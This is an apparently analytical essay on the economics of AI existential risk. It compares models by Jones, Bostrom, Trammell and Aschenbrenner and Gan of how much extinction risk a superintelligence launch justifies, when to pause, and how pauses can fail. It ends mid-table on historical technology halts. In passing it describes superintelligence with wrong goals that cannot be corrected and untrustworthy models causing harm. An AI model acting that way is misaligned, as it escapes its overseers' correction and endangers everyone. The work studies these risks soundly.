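Jones's second model more closely resembles a launch of superintelligence. People either adopt the AI or never do, and adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The discount rate, after allowing for births, is 1%.

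The most extreme benefit Jones considers is an immediate jump to infinite consumption. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today, when *c* is 1, and can never exceed 7. If living standards would otherwise stay where they are, infinite consumption would add 1 and extinction would take away 6. The highest extinction risk worth accepting, *G*/(*G* + *L*), would then be 1/7, or about 14%.

But people would get richer without AI too. Over time, ordinary growth would close more and more of the gap between 6 and 7. Once we discount the future and allow for deaths, it would deliver half of what infinite wealth offers. That halves the prize, so the threshold is

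1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or about 7%.

The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in this model.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because both bring people close to the upper limit on utility. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

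New products may raise the ceiling, instead of just bringing people closer to it. Tom Houlden, who has extended Jones's work, cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't have bought modern medicine. If superintelligence doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, and nothing else would have raised it, the threshold for infinite wealth would rise from 7% to 54%. Anyone who expects AI to bring new kinds of good things therefore has a reason to think 7% is too low.

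### Why longer life changes the answer

The last two columns of the table show what happens if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With γ at 2 or 3, the thresholds rise to between 25% and 30%.

Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of death. Extra consumption is worth less and less as people approach the ceiling on utility, but an extra year of life brings another full year of utility. With a 1% discount rate and a 1% annual death rate, people's expected remaining life counts as 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years leaves an expected 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 25%. With γ at 2, adding infinite wealth raises the threshold only to 30%.

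If AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero, because extinction would destroy an enormous future that even infinite wealth would improve only slightly. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90% in Jones's example, even with γ at 3.

The second result depends heavily on an assumption about births. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and someone who cares about the distant future gives great weight to the extra people. He also tries a version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. In that version, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high but well below 90%.

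Someone who cares about the next million years would lose very little by waiting a few decades for a safer launch, so a high threshold for acceptable risk is not a reason to hurry.

### Why Bostrom's thresholds are so much higher

Bostrom's simplest model allows a risk of up to 97%, compared with 7% or 30% in Jones's. Most of the difference comes from the lifespans Bostrom and Jones assume. We can see this by keeping Jones's utility function, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, and changing only the lifespans and the discount rate.

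| Life expectancy without and with AI | Discount rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 years | 1% | 7% |
| 100 and 200 years | 1% | 30% |
| 40 and 1,400 years | 3% | 50% |
| 40 and 1,400 years | 1% | 72% |
| 40 and 1,400 years | None | 97% |

With Bostrom's lifespans and no discounting, Jones's model gives the same answer as Bostrom's. Jones includes infinite wealth and Bostrom's simplest model leaves out money, but this difference hardly affects the answer.

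Jones's γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, while Bostrom's measures how quickly extra length and quality of life do, so their values of 2 and 0.26 don't contradict each other. Someone who cares little about owning a second house might still care a great deal about living another century. With lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, Bostrom's γ lowers the threshold for acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%.

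The health-economics studies behind Bostrom's value support a range of about 0.15 to 0.35, but they covered only people with ordinary lifespans, so that range may not hold for lives lasting centuries. If a longer life could be worth at most twice as much as the 40 years people can expect now, the threshold would be about 49%.

Bostrom counts only people already alive, whereas Jones includes future births, though at a 1% discount rate these change the result less than one might expect. Jones's higher thresholds come from longer lives too, so both models depend heavily on whether superintelligence would slow ageing.

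### A much stricter threshold

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a very different figure. If γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year, people should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. This is surprising because a γ of 1.5 should make people more willing to gamble than Jones's values of 2 or 3.

The reason is that the paper sets utility to zero at a bare subsistence level of consumption and starts the world far above it. Its results fit a starting level about 47,000 times subsistence, which is roughly an American's annual consumption in dollars if subsistence is one dollar a year. People are then within half a percent of the highest possible utility, so AI can barely raise it. A year of life would also be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million. With Jones's figure of six years, the same formula gives a threshold of about 16%.

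The paper's conclusion about spending is more robust. Under logarithmic utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, they should still give up 80%. Even after cuts this large, people would regain their original standard of living within about seven years if consumption grew by 30% a year.

### Spending and pausing to lower the risk

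Jones later took up the same problem for people who assume that AI is coming anyway, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per head.

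Not all of that is worth spending, because money may not remove much of the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Half of this risk would remain however much was spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the other half. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. Including one the same size as the present population raises the best level of spending in the main example from 15.8% to 29.5%.

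Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But 1% of American GDP is almost $300 billion a year, while *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but it would have to grow thousands of times larger to reach even Jones's lower figure.

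Economic growth without AI can also reduce the risk worth taking. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to Jones's first model, with ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. Because people would get richer anyway, they have less reason to run the AI, and in one case the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In his examples, such a pause could raise the value of the future by up to 3.3% or lower it by about 0.4%. The pause helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and people either care a lot about the future or can reduce the risk quickly.

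When Houlden let people choose the length of the pause, the best choice was often not to pause at all. In August 2025 he reported that his program had mistakenly found the best plan among similar ones rather than the best overall. A corrected version recommends pauses that the first missed. This mistake is easy to make because a short pause can be worse than none even when a long one would be better than either. Houlden left the original table in his post, and anyone who relies on that table will underestimate the case for waiting.

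### Ten per cent of people, or a 10% chance of losing everyone

Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that taking this into account could lower his thresholds.

They have good reason to think so, since a real population can recover from losing a tenth of its members but not from extinction. Jones's second model does not capture this difference because births in it are proportional to population, so a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller than it would have been.

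*The Economics of p(doom)* makes a similar point about evolution. Having children protects a family line against the death of one member but not against a disaster that kills everyone, so natural selection should have made people more averse to shared risks than to individual ones. The paper suggests accounting for this extra aversion by raising the discount rate, but that doesn't work for a single immediate risk. With γ at 1.5, raising the rate from 3% to 5% lowers the paper's threshold only from 0.280% to 0.278%.

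It is simpler to count extinction as worse than the sum of the individual losses. If it is twice as bad, Jones's threshold for infinite wealth falls from 7% to about 4%, and his threshold with a halved death rate falls from 30% to 18%. If it is ten times as bad, they fall to 0.8% and 4%. The assumption that extinction is no worse than the sum of the individual losses therefore matters about as much as anything else in the model, and people who want humanity to continue for its own sake should reject it.

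### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The most widely quoted estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

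The median is below Jones's 7% threshold and the mean is well above it. Someone who trusted all the respondents equally should use the mean, because the expected loss depends on the average probability.

Individual estimates vary even more. The table uses figures collected in *The Economics of p(doom)*, except for the survey and Irving's estimate. Superforecasters are people with unusually good prediction records, and Metaculus is a forecasting website. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI.

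| Who | Estimate | Below 7%? | Below 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus users | About 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Surveyed researchers (mean) | 16% | No | Yes |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | No | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | No | No |
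| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | No | No |

If AI's benefits include longer life, many well-known estimates of catastrophe risk pass Jones's test, including those of several people who have warned loudly about the danger. Most of these estimates fail if AI would only make people richer.

These figures are judgements. The survey's respondents each gave a number, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no objective probability to check such numbers against. The figures also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% before the discussion began, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. Metaculus users may lean towards low estimates, because if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to penalise the forecasters who predicted survival.

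People also mean different things by catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Many people might survive such an event. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that even a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Both points suggest the risk of extinction is lower than some of these figures.

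Another problem makes the figures too low. Jones's thresholds apply to the risk if people launch the technology, but many estimates also allow for the possibility that nobody builds it. *The Economics of p(doom)* shows how this works by dividing the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over important decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (*p*₃), and that goals which were right at first later go wrong and can't be corrected (*p*₄). The total is

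*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each probability is 50%, the total risk is about 19%, close to Bengio's estimate. But once the technology has arrived, *p*₁ is 100% and the risk rises to 37.5%. This second figure is the right one to compare with the 30% limit, so the bet fails the test, even though 19% would have passed.

Some experts reject the whole exercise. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics, but doubts that it can keep improving itself without people to supply the new ideas. If he is right, the danger is further off. But someone who thinks he is 90% likely to be right could still put the risk at several per cent, which is enough to matter at Jones's lower thresholds.

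### What evidence could narrow the range

Economists usually estimate γ from how people save and handle financial risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes its value of 1.5 from such studies, but warns that applying it to extinction is "uncharted territory". Doing so assumes that the number describing how people spread their spending over time also describes how they feel about the end of humanity, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

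A better test would be to see how the value of life changes with income. If γ is 2, someone twice as rich as the average American should pay about 4.3 times as much for an extra year of life, compared with only about 2.2 times as much under logarithmic utility. Researchers could look for this difference in the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, or in what people spend on safety in richer and poorer countries. The results would help them choose between a threshold of 5% and one of 35% for an AI that brings 10% growth, though they would be less informative about how people 55 times richer than anyone in the data would value life.

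Surveys could also test whether people see a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of one person in ten, and measure how much risk they would accept for a life of 200 or 1,400 years. People might change their answers after reflection, and a majority's willingness to gamble wouldn't settle whether it has the right to gamble with everyone else's lives. But the answers would replace some of the assumptions that now largely determine these models' results.

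In Jones's second model, halving the death rate raises the threshold for acceptable risk far more than increasing γ, the measure of risk aversion, from 2 to 3 lowers it. Evidence on whether medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence could therefore matter more than a better estimate of γ.

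## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Jones and Bostrom weigh the risk of launching superintelligence against its benefits. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival must also consider all other threats to it, both before and after the launch. Supporters of speed can therefore argue, without appealing to wealth or longer lives, that if humanity is passing through a dangerous period, it may be safer to get through it quickly.

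Whether faster progress lowers total risk depends on where the risk comes from. State risk accumulates while the world stays in a given condition. Every year in which countries keep nuclear weapons ready brings some chance of nuclear war, so 20 such years are about twice as dangerous as 10. Transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another, such as the first launch of superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes transition risk as a spike. After the launch, total risk stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a safe superintelligence can prevent others.

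### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone, supposing that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, *A*. That chance can rise as people learn to engineer viruses and fall as they learn to make vaccines. Adding up δ over all future years gives the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−*X*).

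We can add up the same danger by level of technology instead of by year:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) · (d*A*/d*t*)^(−1) d*A*.

Here d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress, so its inverse is the time spent at each level. Doubling the speed halves that time, and therefore the risk from each level.

Suppose technology has to pass through three stages, with yearly risks of 0.2%, 1% and 0.4%, before the world becomes safe. If each stage lasts 20 years, the cumulative risk is 0.32 and the chance of survival is about 73%. Halving each stage to ten years cuts the cumulative risk to 0.16 and raises the chance of survival to 85%. Yet in year 15, people in the faster world face a yearly risk of 1%, five times as high as in the slower one. Acceleration could easily look like a mistake to them, even though it improves humanity's chance of survival.

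If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast technology advances. It is also certain if the risk falls towards zero too slowly. A permanent acceleration in progress can sometimes make the risk fall fast enough to remove that certainty, but a temporary one can't. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology improves by the same amount each year, the risk falls to a half of 1%, then a third, and so on, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology doubles every year, the risk halves every year, and the total risk over all time is only about 2%.

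Stopping progress altogether would be fatal in this model, because the world would face the same yearly risk for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the 20th century's nuclear standoffs again.

The newsletter post *AI acceleration* uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to support the view that progress makes societies wealthy and capable enough to handle new problems. But their result applies only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together, including the protective ones. They give an example in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that technology doesn't affect. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is years from now. If the risk starts at 1% a year and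 technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk over all time is about 2%. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, a catastrophe is eventually certain. People who fear that AI will advance faster than the institutions meant to control it have something like the second case in mind.

### When the danger comes from speed

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly danger depend on speed as well. They make it proportional to (d*A*/d*t*)^ζ, where ζ measures how sharply danger rises with speed. Changing variables as before, the risk from each level of technology is then proportional to

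(d*A*/d*t*)^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves it. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed makes each year twice as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Russian roulette works the same way, since the risk depends on how many times people pull the trigger, not how quickly. Jones's models of AI also have this property. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

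With ζ at 1, stopping before a dangerous technology avoids its risk, but reaching the same technology later does not reduce that risk. Delaying the same launch therefore needs another justification, such as safety work done in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow growth gives governments time to write rules and scientists time to develop remedies, and that harms may be harder to reduce once a technology is widely used.

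When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed may be in the middle. Suppose a stretch of progress takes *T* years, with a state risk of 0.5% a year and a cumulative transition risk of 2/*T* (so ζ is 2). The total is 0.25 if the stretch takes ten years, 0.20 if it takes 20 and 0.25 if it takes 40, so the chance of survival is about 82% at the middle speed and 78% at the other two. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth reduces risk as well as making people richer.

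### Richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger eventually falls because safety is a luxury. In their 2024 model, technology determines the maximum that people can consume, and a planner decides how much of that to give up for safety. As in Jones's models, richer people miss the lost consumption less and have more to lose. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the danger grows with technology. Later, spending on safety rises fast enough to bring the danger down.

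Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used it to explain why pollution may worsen and then improve as countries develop. In this model, the danger falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving for ever only if the risk aversion coefficient γ is above 1. If it is lower, people keep finding extra consumption too attractive to give up for safety.

With γ at 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and an extra transition risk of 1.1% would cancel the gain. The same model therefore gives little support for launching superintelligence sooner if doing so makes the launch even slightly more dangerous.

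Policy can also make speed safer when the risk comes from transitions. If two dangerous experiments happen at once, some precautions protect against both. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses works however many laboratories are handling them, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The more precautions cover several experiments at once, the stronger the case for speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their argument doesn't count against regulation, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner. They also assume that policymakers balance safety against consumption correctly, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that real policy falls far short of this. If a society gets richer without spending more on safety, its risk rises as in the first half of the curve but doesn't fall afterwards.

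### How small changes reverse the answer

Suppose superintelligence would end all other existential risks, which until then total 0.5% a year. If people launch it after 40 years with a transition risk of 5%, their chance of survival is 0.995^40 × 0.95, or about 78%. If they launch it after 20 years with a transition risk of 15%, their chance is 0.995^20 × 0.85, or about 77%.

| Yearly state risk | Transition risk on the fast path | Survival, slow path | Survival, fast path |
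|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| 0.6% | 15% | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 91.3% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 15% | 63.6% | 69.5% |

The fast path becomes safer if state risk rises by a tenth of a percentage point, or if the fast path's transition risk falls by two points. In the first row, doubling the speed roughly triples the transition risk, which corresponds to a ζ of about 2.7. If ζ were 2.5, the fast path would be safer. Nobody knows these numbers that precisely, so two careful people could easily disagree about which path is safer.

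In his 2026 paper, Bostrom describes a simple rule that Damon Binder proposed in 2021 for choosing the date. Let *a*(*t*) be the chance that a launch in year *t* would be safe, and *s* the background risk per year. The chance of reaching a safe launch and surviving it is e^(−*st*) · *a*(*t*), which rises with further waiting as long as

*a*′(*t*)/*a*(*t*) > *s*.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the annual state risk. In the example, that chance rises from 85% to 95% between year 20 and year 40, or by about 0.56% a year. This is barely more than the state risk of 0.5% a year, so the two paths have similar total risk.

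Under this rule, neither date is necessarily the best. If safety researchers made nine of those ten points of progress in the first five years, people could launch in year 25 with a transition risk of 6%. Their chance of survival would be about 83%, higher than on either path.

### How long a delay can be worth

Binder's rule counts only whether humanity reaches a good future, and ignores how soon. Bostrom defended that priority in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies means at least ten trillion fewer potential human lives. Even so, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delay would waste only about 1% of a billion-year future.

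Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes the essay's conclusion that for utilitarians who count all future people equally, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". The recommended waits are far shorter in Bostrom's 2026 timing tables, which count only people already alive.

The ten-million-year figure accounts for what people would lose through delay but omits the risk that they go extinct while waiting. For a cut in risk of one percentage point to justify that delay, the yearly risk of extinction while waiting would have to be below about one in a billion. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes may alone exceed that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the geological record and the survival of other mammals, that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. At that upper limit, a one-point cut would justify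 a delay of up to about 8,700 years.

Dangers that people create would shorten this much further. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over a century. Ord puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each. His estimates for newer technology are much higher, at 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. The table spreads each risk evenly over the century.

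| Dangers other than AI | Risk per year | Delay that a one-point cut in AI risk would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers, upper limit | 0.0001% | 8,700 years |
| Ord's natural, nuclear and environmental risks | 0.003% | About 300 years |
| All of Ord's risks apart from AI | 0.09% | About 11 years |
| Yearly figure from the economist Nicholas Stern | 0.1% | 10 years |

On these estimates, the 0.5% in the worked example is about five times too high, and the slow path is clearly safer. But the higher figures come almost entirely from judgements about technologies that barely exist yet, and Ord's estimate for unforeseen dangers is necessarily a guess. The risk may also change over the century. Bostrom thinks it is likely to rise as powerful technologies other than AI emerge, though he gives no figures.

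McAleese estimated in 2022 that a superintelligence launched immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. If he is right, a year's delay removes roughly ten times as much risk as it adds. He admits that both figures are very uncertain, and the yearly reduction is little more than a guess.

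### What AI does to other dangers

Most of Ord's non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics and other new technologies, whose dangers McAleese treats as transition risks. Ord's estimates allow a rough test of the idea that superintelligence, if it came first, could be the last transition risk humanity faces. Ord puts the risk from AI this century at 10%, and his other technological risks add up to about 8%. If humanity faced all of those before AI, its chance of surviving both would be about 83%. Launching AI first would therefore be safer if it ended the other risks and the haste didn't raise the risk from AI above about 17%.

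This comparison overstates the case for speed because it assumes the alternative is to hold AI back until every other danger has passed. A ten-year delay would expose people to only a small part of the 8%. McAleese prefers to slow all the dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as pandemic defences. That would allow time for safety work without leaving people exposed to the other dangers, but governments would have to restrain several technologies at once.

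The argument also assumes that superintelligence would protect effectively against other risks. Bostrom expects a well-behaved one to help countries avoid war and to counter new biological weapons. In the worked example, if superintelligence eliminated the other risks, the fast path would be safer over 40 years only if its transition risk were below 14.1%. If it only halved them, that threshold would fall to 9.7%. If it left them unchanged, launching it early would bring no safety benefit.

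AI can also add to state risk long before anyone builds superintelligence. A released AI model may help an attacker at any time, and an untrustworthy one has more chances to cause harm the longer it runs. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies the two kinds of risk to AI. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Gan takes the model's main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of the group's scenarios, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

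The value of pausing for a month is then

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the monthly rate at which safety research reduces later danger, *A* is now the cumulative risk still ahead, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start, *m* is 0.086 (enough to remove about 8.3% of later danger in a month), *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause is worth about 0.117. It would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

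The value of a pause falls as AI becomes more capable, because the current model grows more dangerous and less danger remains to be prevented. After about month 16 of the 18, a pause makes things worse. A developer who waits for unmistakable signs of danger before pausing may therefore have waited too long. (This assumes that the danger ends with the period, so that nothing learned in a late pause is of any use afterwards.)

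### Whether safety work keeps up

The benefit of slowing down in Gan's model comes mostly from safety research. If the research achieved nothing, a rule that stretched the 18 months to 30 by limiting the computing power for AI development would raise the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points, since people would spend longer with dangerous models. Some pauses would still help slightly, because computing power keeps growing during a pause and developers would afterwards pass through the most dangerous levels faster. But this holds only if ζ is 1. If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, the faster progress after a pause could add to the risk.

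Gan writes that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. The 8.3% a month figure comes from fitting the model to another AI Futures Project judgement, that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Amodei thinks capability is advancing faster than safety work, but that current models make safety research much more productive, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement.

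How much of that research happens depends partly on competition. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan calculates that three racing companies would get through the same period in 18 months. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend it to 69 months and reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These numbers depend on the guesses behind the scenario, but the gap is so large that the companies' own choices are poor evidence about the safest speed.

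Real policy also falls short of the well-chosen policy that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. The White House accord on superintelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce some danger but not to slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before by going faster.

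### What to measure

Researchers could estimate ζ by comparing similar advances in AI that companies made at different speeds. If faster advances led to about as many serious incidents as slower ones, ζ would be close to 1 and speed itself would add little risk. If an advance made twice as fast led to twice as many incidents, ζ would be about 2. But the incidents so far have been small, and a fatal one might have different causes.

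They could also test last year's safety methods on this year's models. Gan finds that the best time to pause depends on whether old knowledge still works. If it does, a 12-month pause is most useful at the start. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete by the end of the period, while safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in.

The most useful evidence about background risk would concern engineered pandemics, which Ord ranks among the largest dangers other than AI. Researchers could track how much AI helps untrained people make a dangerous virus, and how much it speeds up detecting outbreaks and producing vaccines. If defenders gained more than attackers, state risk would fall even without superintelligence, and there would be less reason to hurry.

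These measurements would not have to be very precise. If background risk is 0.09% a year and a launch today would have a 90% chance of being safe, Binder's rule favours waiting whenever a year of work would raise that chance by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI systems already in use added another 1% a year, safety work would have to raise that chance by about one percentage point a year to justify the delay.

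## Whether release or delay is harder to undo

Binder's rule and most of the other arguments for waiting depend on the assumptions that a launch is final and that people will end a delay at the right moment. Neither assumption is reliable, because developers can withdraw some AI systems after releasing them, and a pause might never end.

### Two posts from November 2026

On November 10, Grace wrote that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure we don't stop it too much. If regulators get the rules wrong, she expects the usual result to be some unintended slowing, which she considers a small loss. She also doubts a halt would last extremely long, because people won't forget about a technology that could help them so much. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks they trust future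 people too little and would sacrifice a great deal to keep the decision with the present generation.

On November 30, wolajacy described the opposite fear. In this account, AI progress comes from both Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing, and rising investment. Investment matters more in the short run, but it depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. A pause would frighten away investors, who would be hard to win back. Wolajacy therefore expects a pause to cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest, in which only Moore's law would still drive progress.

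But Moore's law alone could eventually bring the technology back within reach. Suppose a pause permanently cut spending on AI by 90%, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. The smaller budget would buy as much computing as today's after log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about eight years. After a 99% cut it would take about 17 years, and better algorithms would shorten both delays. AI has also been through two winters, beginning in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and funding recovered after each. Wolajacy's premises therefore support a long delay better than a permanent one.

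A long delay still cannot be undone for anyone who dies during it. At today's death rate, about a billion people would die in 17 years, some of whom superintelligence might have saved. Grace's argument is about whether humanity gets another chance, but many people now alive would die before that chance came.

How much risk of a permanent ban we should accept also depends on how good life would be without the technology. In the 1-10-0 bet, suppose a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but might never end. On the linear scale, a permanent ban loses 9 of the 10 units of value that extinction would destroy, so the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 12.5%. On the bounded scale, where the present is already worth more than half as much as success, the limit is about 29%. Grace can therefore call the stakes of over-regulation minuscule only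 if she is also right that a halt would almost certainly end.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Only one is that a temporary moratorium becomes a permanent ban, but he explains in some detail how that could happen. People often put off something unpleasant, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. Leaders might likewise decide "not today" when the launch date arrives, and decide the same at the next date.

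Release could be postponed endlessly even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and expect to live for decades, each new group of leaders will have good reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the release date.

A pause may also just move the work elsewhere and restrain only the people most willing to be careful. Development could continue in secret, or in countries that refuse to join. If the rules exempt national security, the work may shift from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.

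Bostrom shares Carlsmith's worry that AI could leap ahead once a pause ends. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary home computers can run dangerous models and nobody can control them, so the delay would have made the eventual release harder to undo.

Campaigners can also lose credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that is needed. The same may happen if people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows. A pause could also cause a recession, and the authorities might need such strong powers to enforce it that society would become less free.

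Measures that prevent one of these failures can make another more likely. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause ends once a rival catches up, so it is very unlikely to become permanent. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of public hostility to AI. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the hardest to evade, but it stops the work everywhere, and Bostrom thinks it is the most likely to become permanent. Grace's confidence that AI development would restart is therefore most plausible for the pauses that offer the least protection.

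Some supporters of a pause would be happy for it to last. *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander's criticism of the "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" approach, describes a plan for a global pause of several decades, during which people would either prepare for superintelligence or "fortify" the pause so it could last indefinitely. Wolajacy's fear is more reasonable if some of those running the pause don't want it to end.

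### What happened to other halted technologies

The table shows five technologies whose progress stopped for a time. Governments or scientists formally halted three of them. The other two, Golden Rice and American nuclear power, stalled without any general ban.

| Technology | How long it stopped | Why | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 (7 months) | Fear that altered microbes would escape | A conference agreed on containment rules |
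| US funding for gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 (38 months) | Laboratory accidents and fear of a pandemic | A new process for reviewing proposals |
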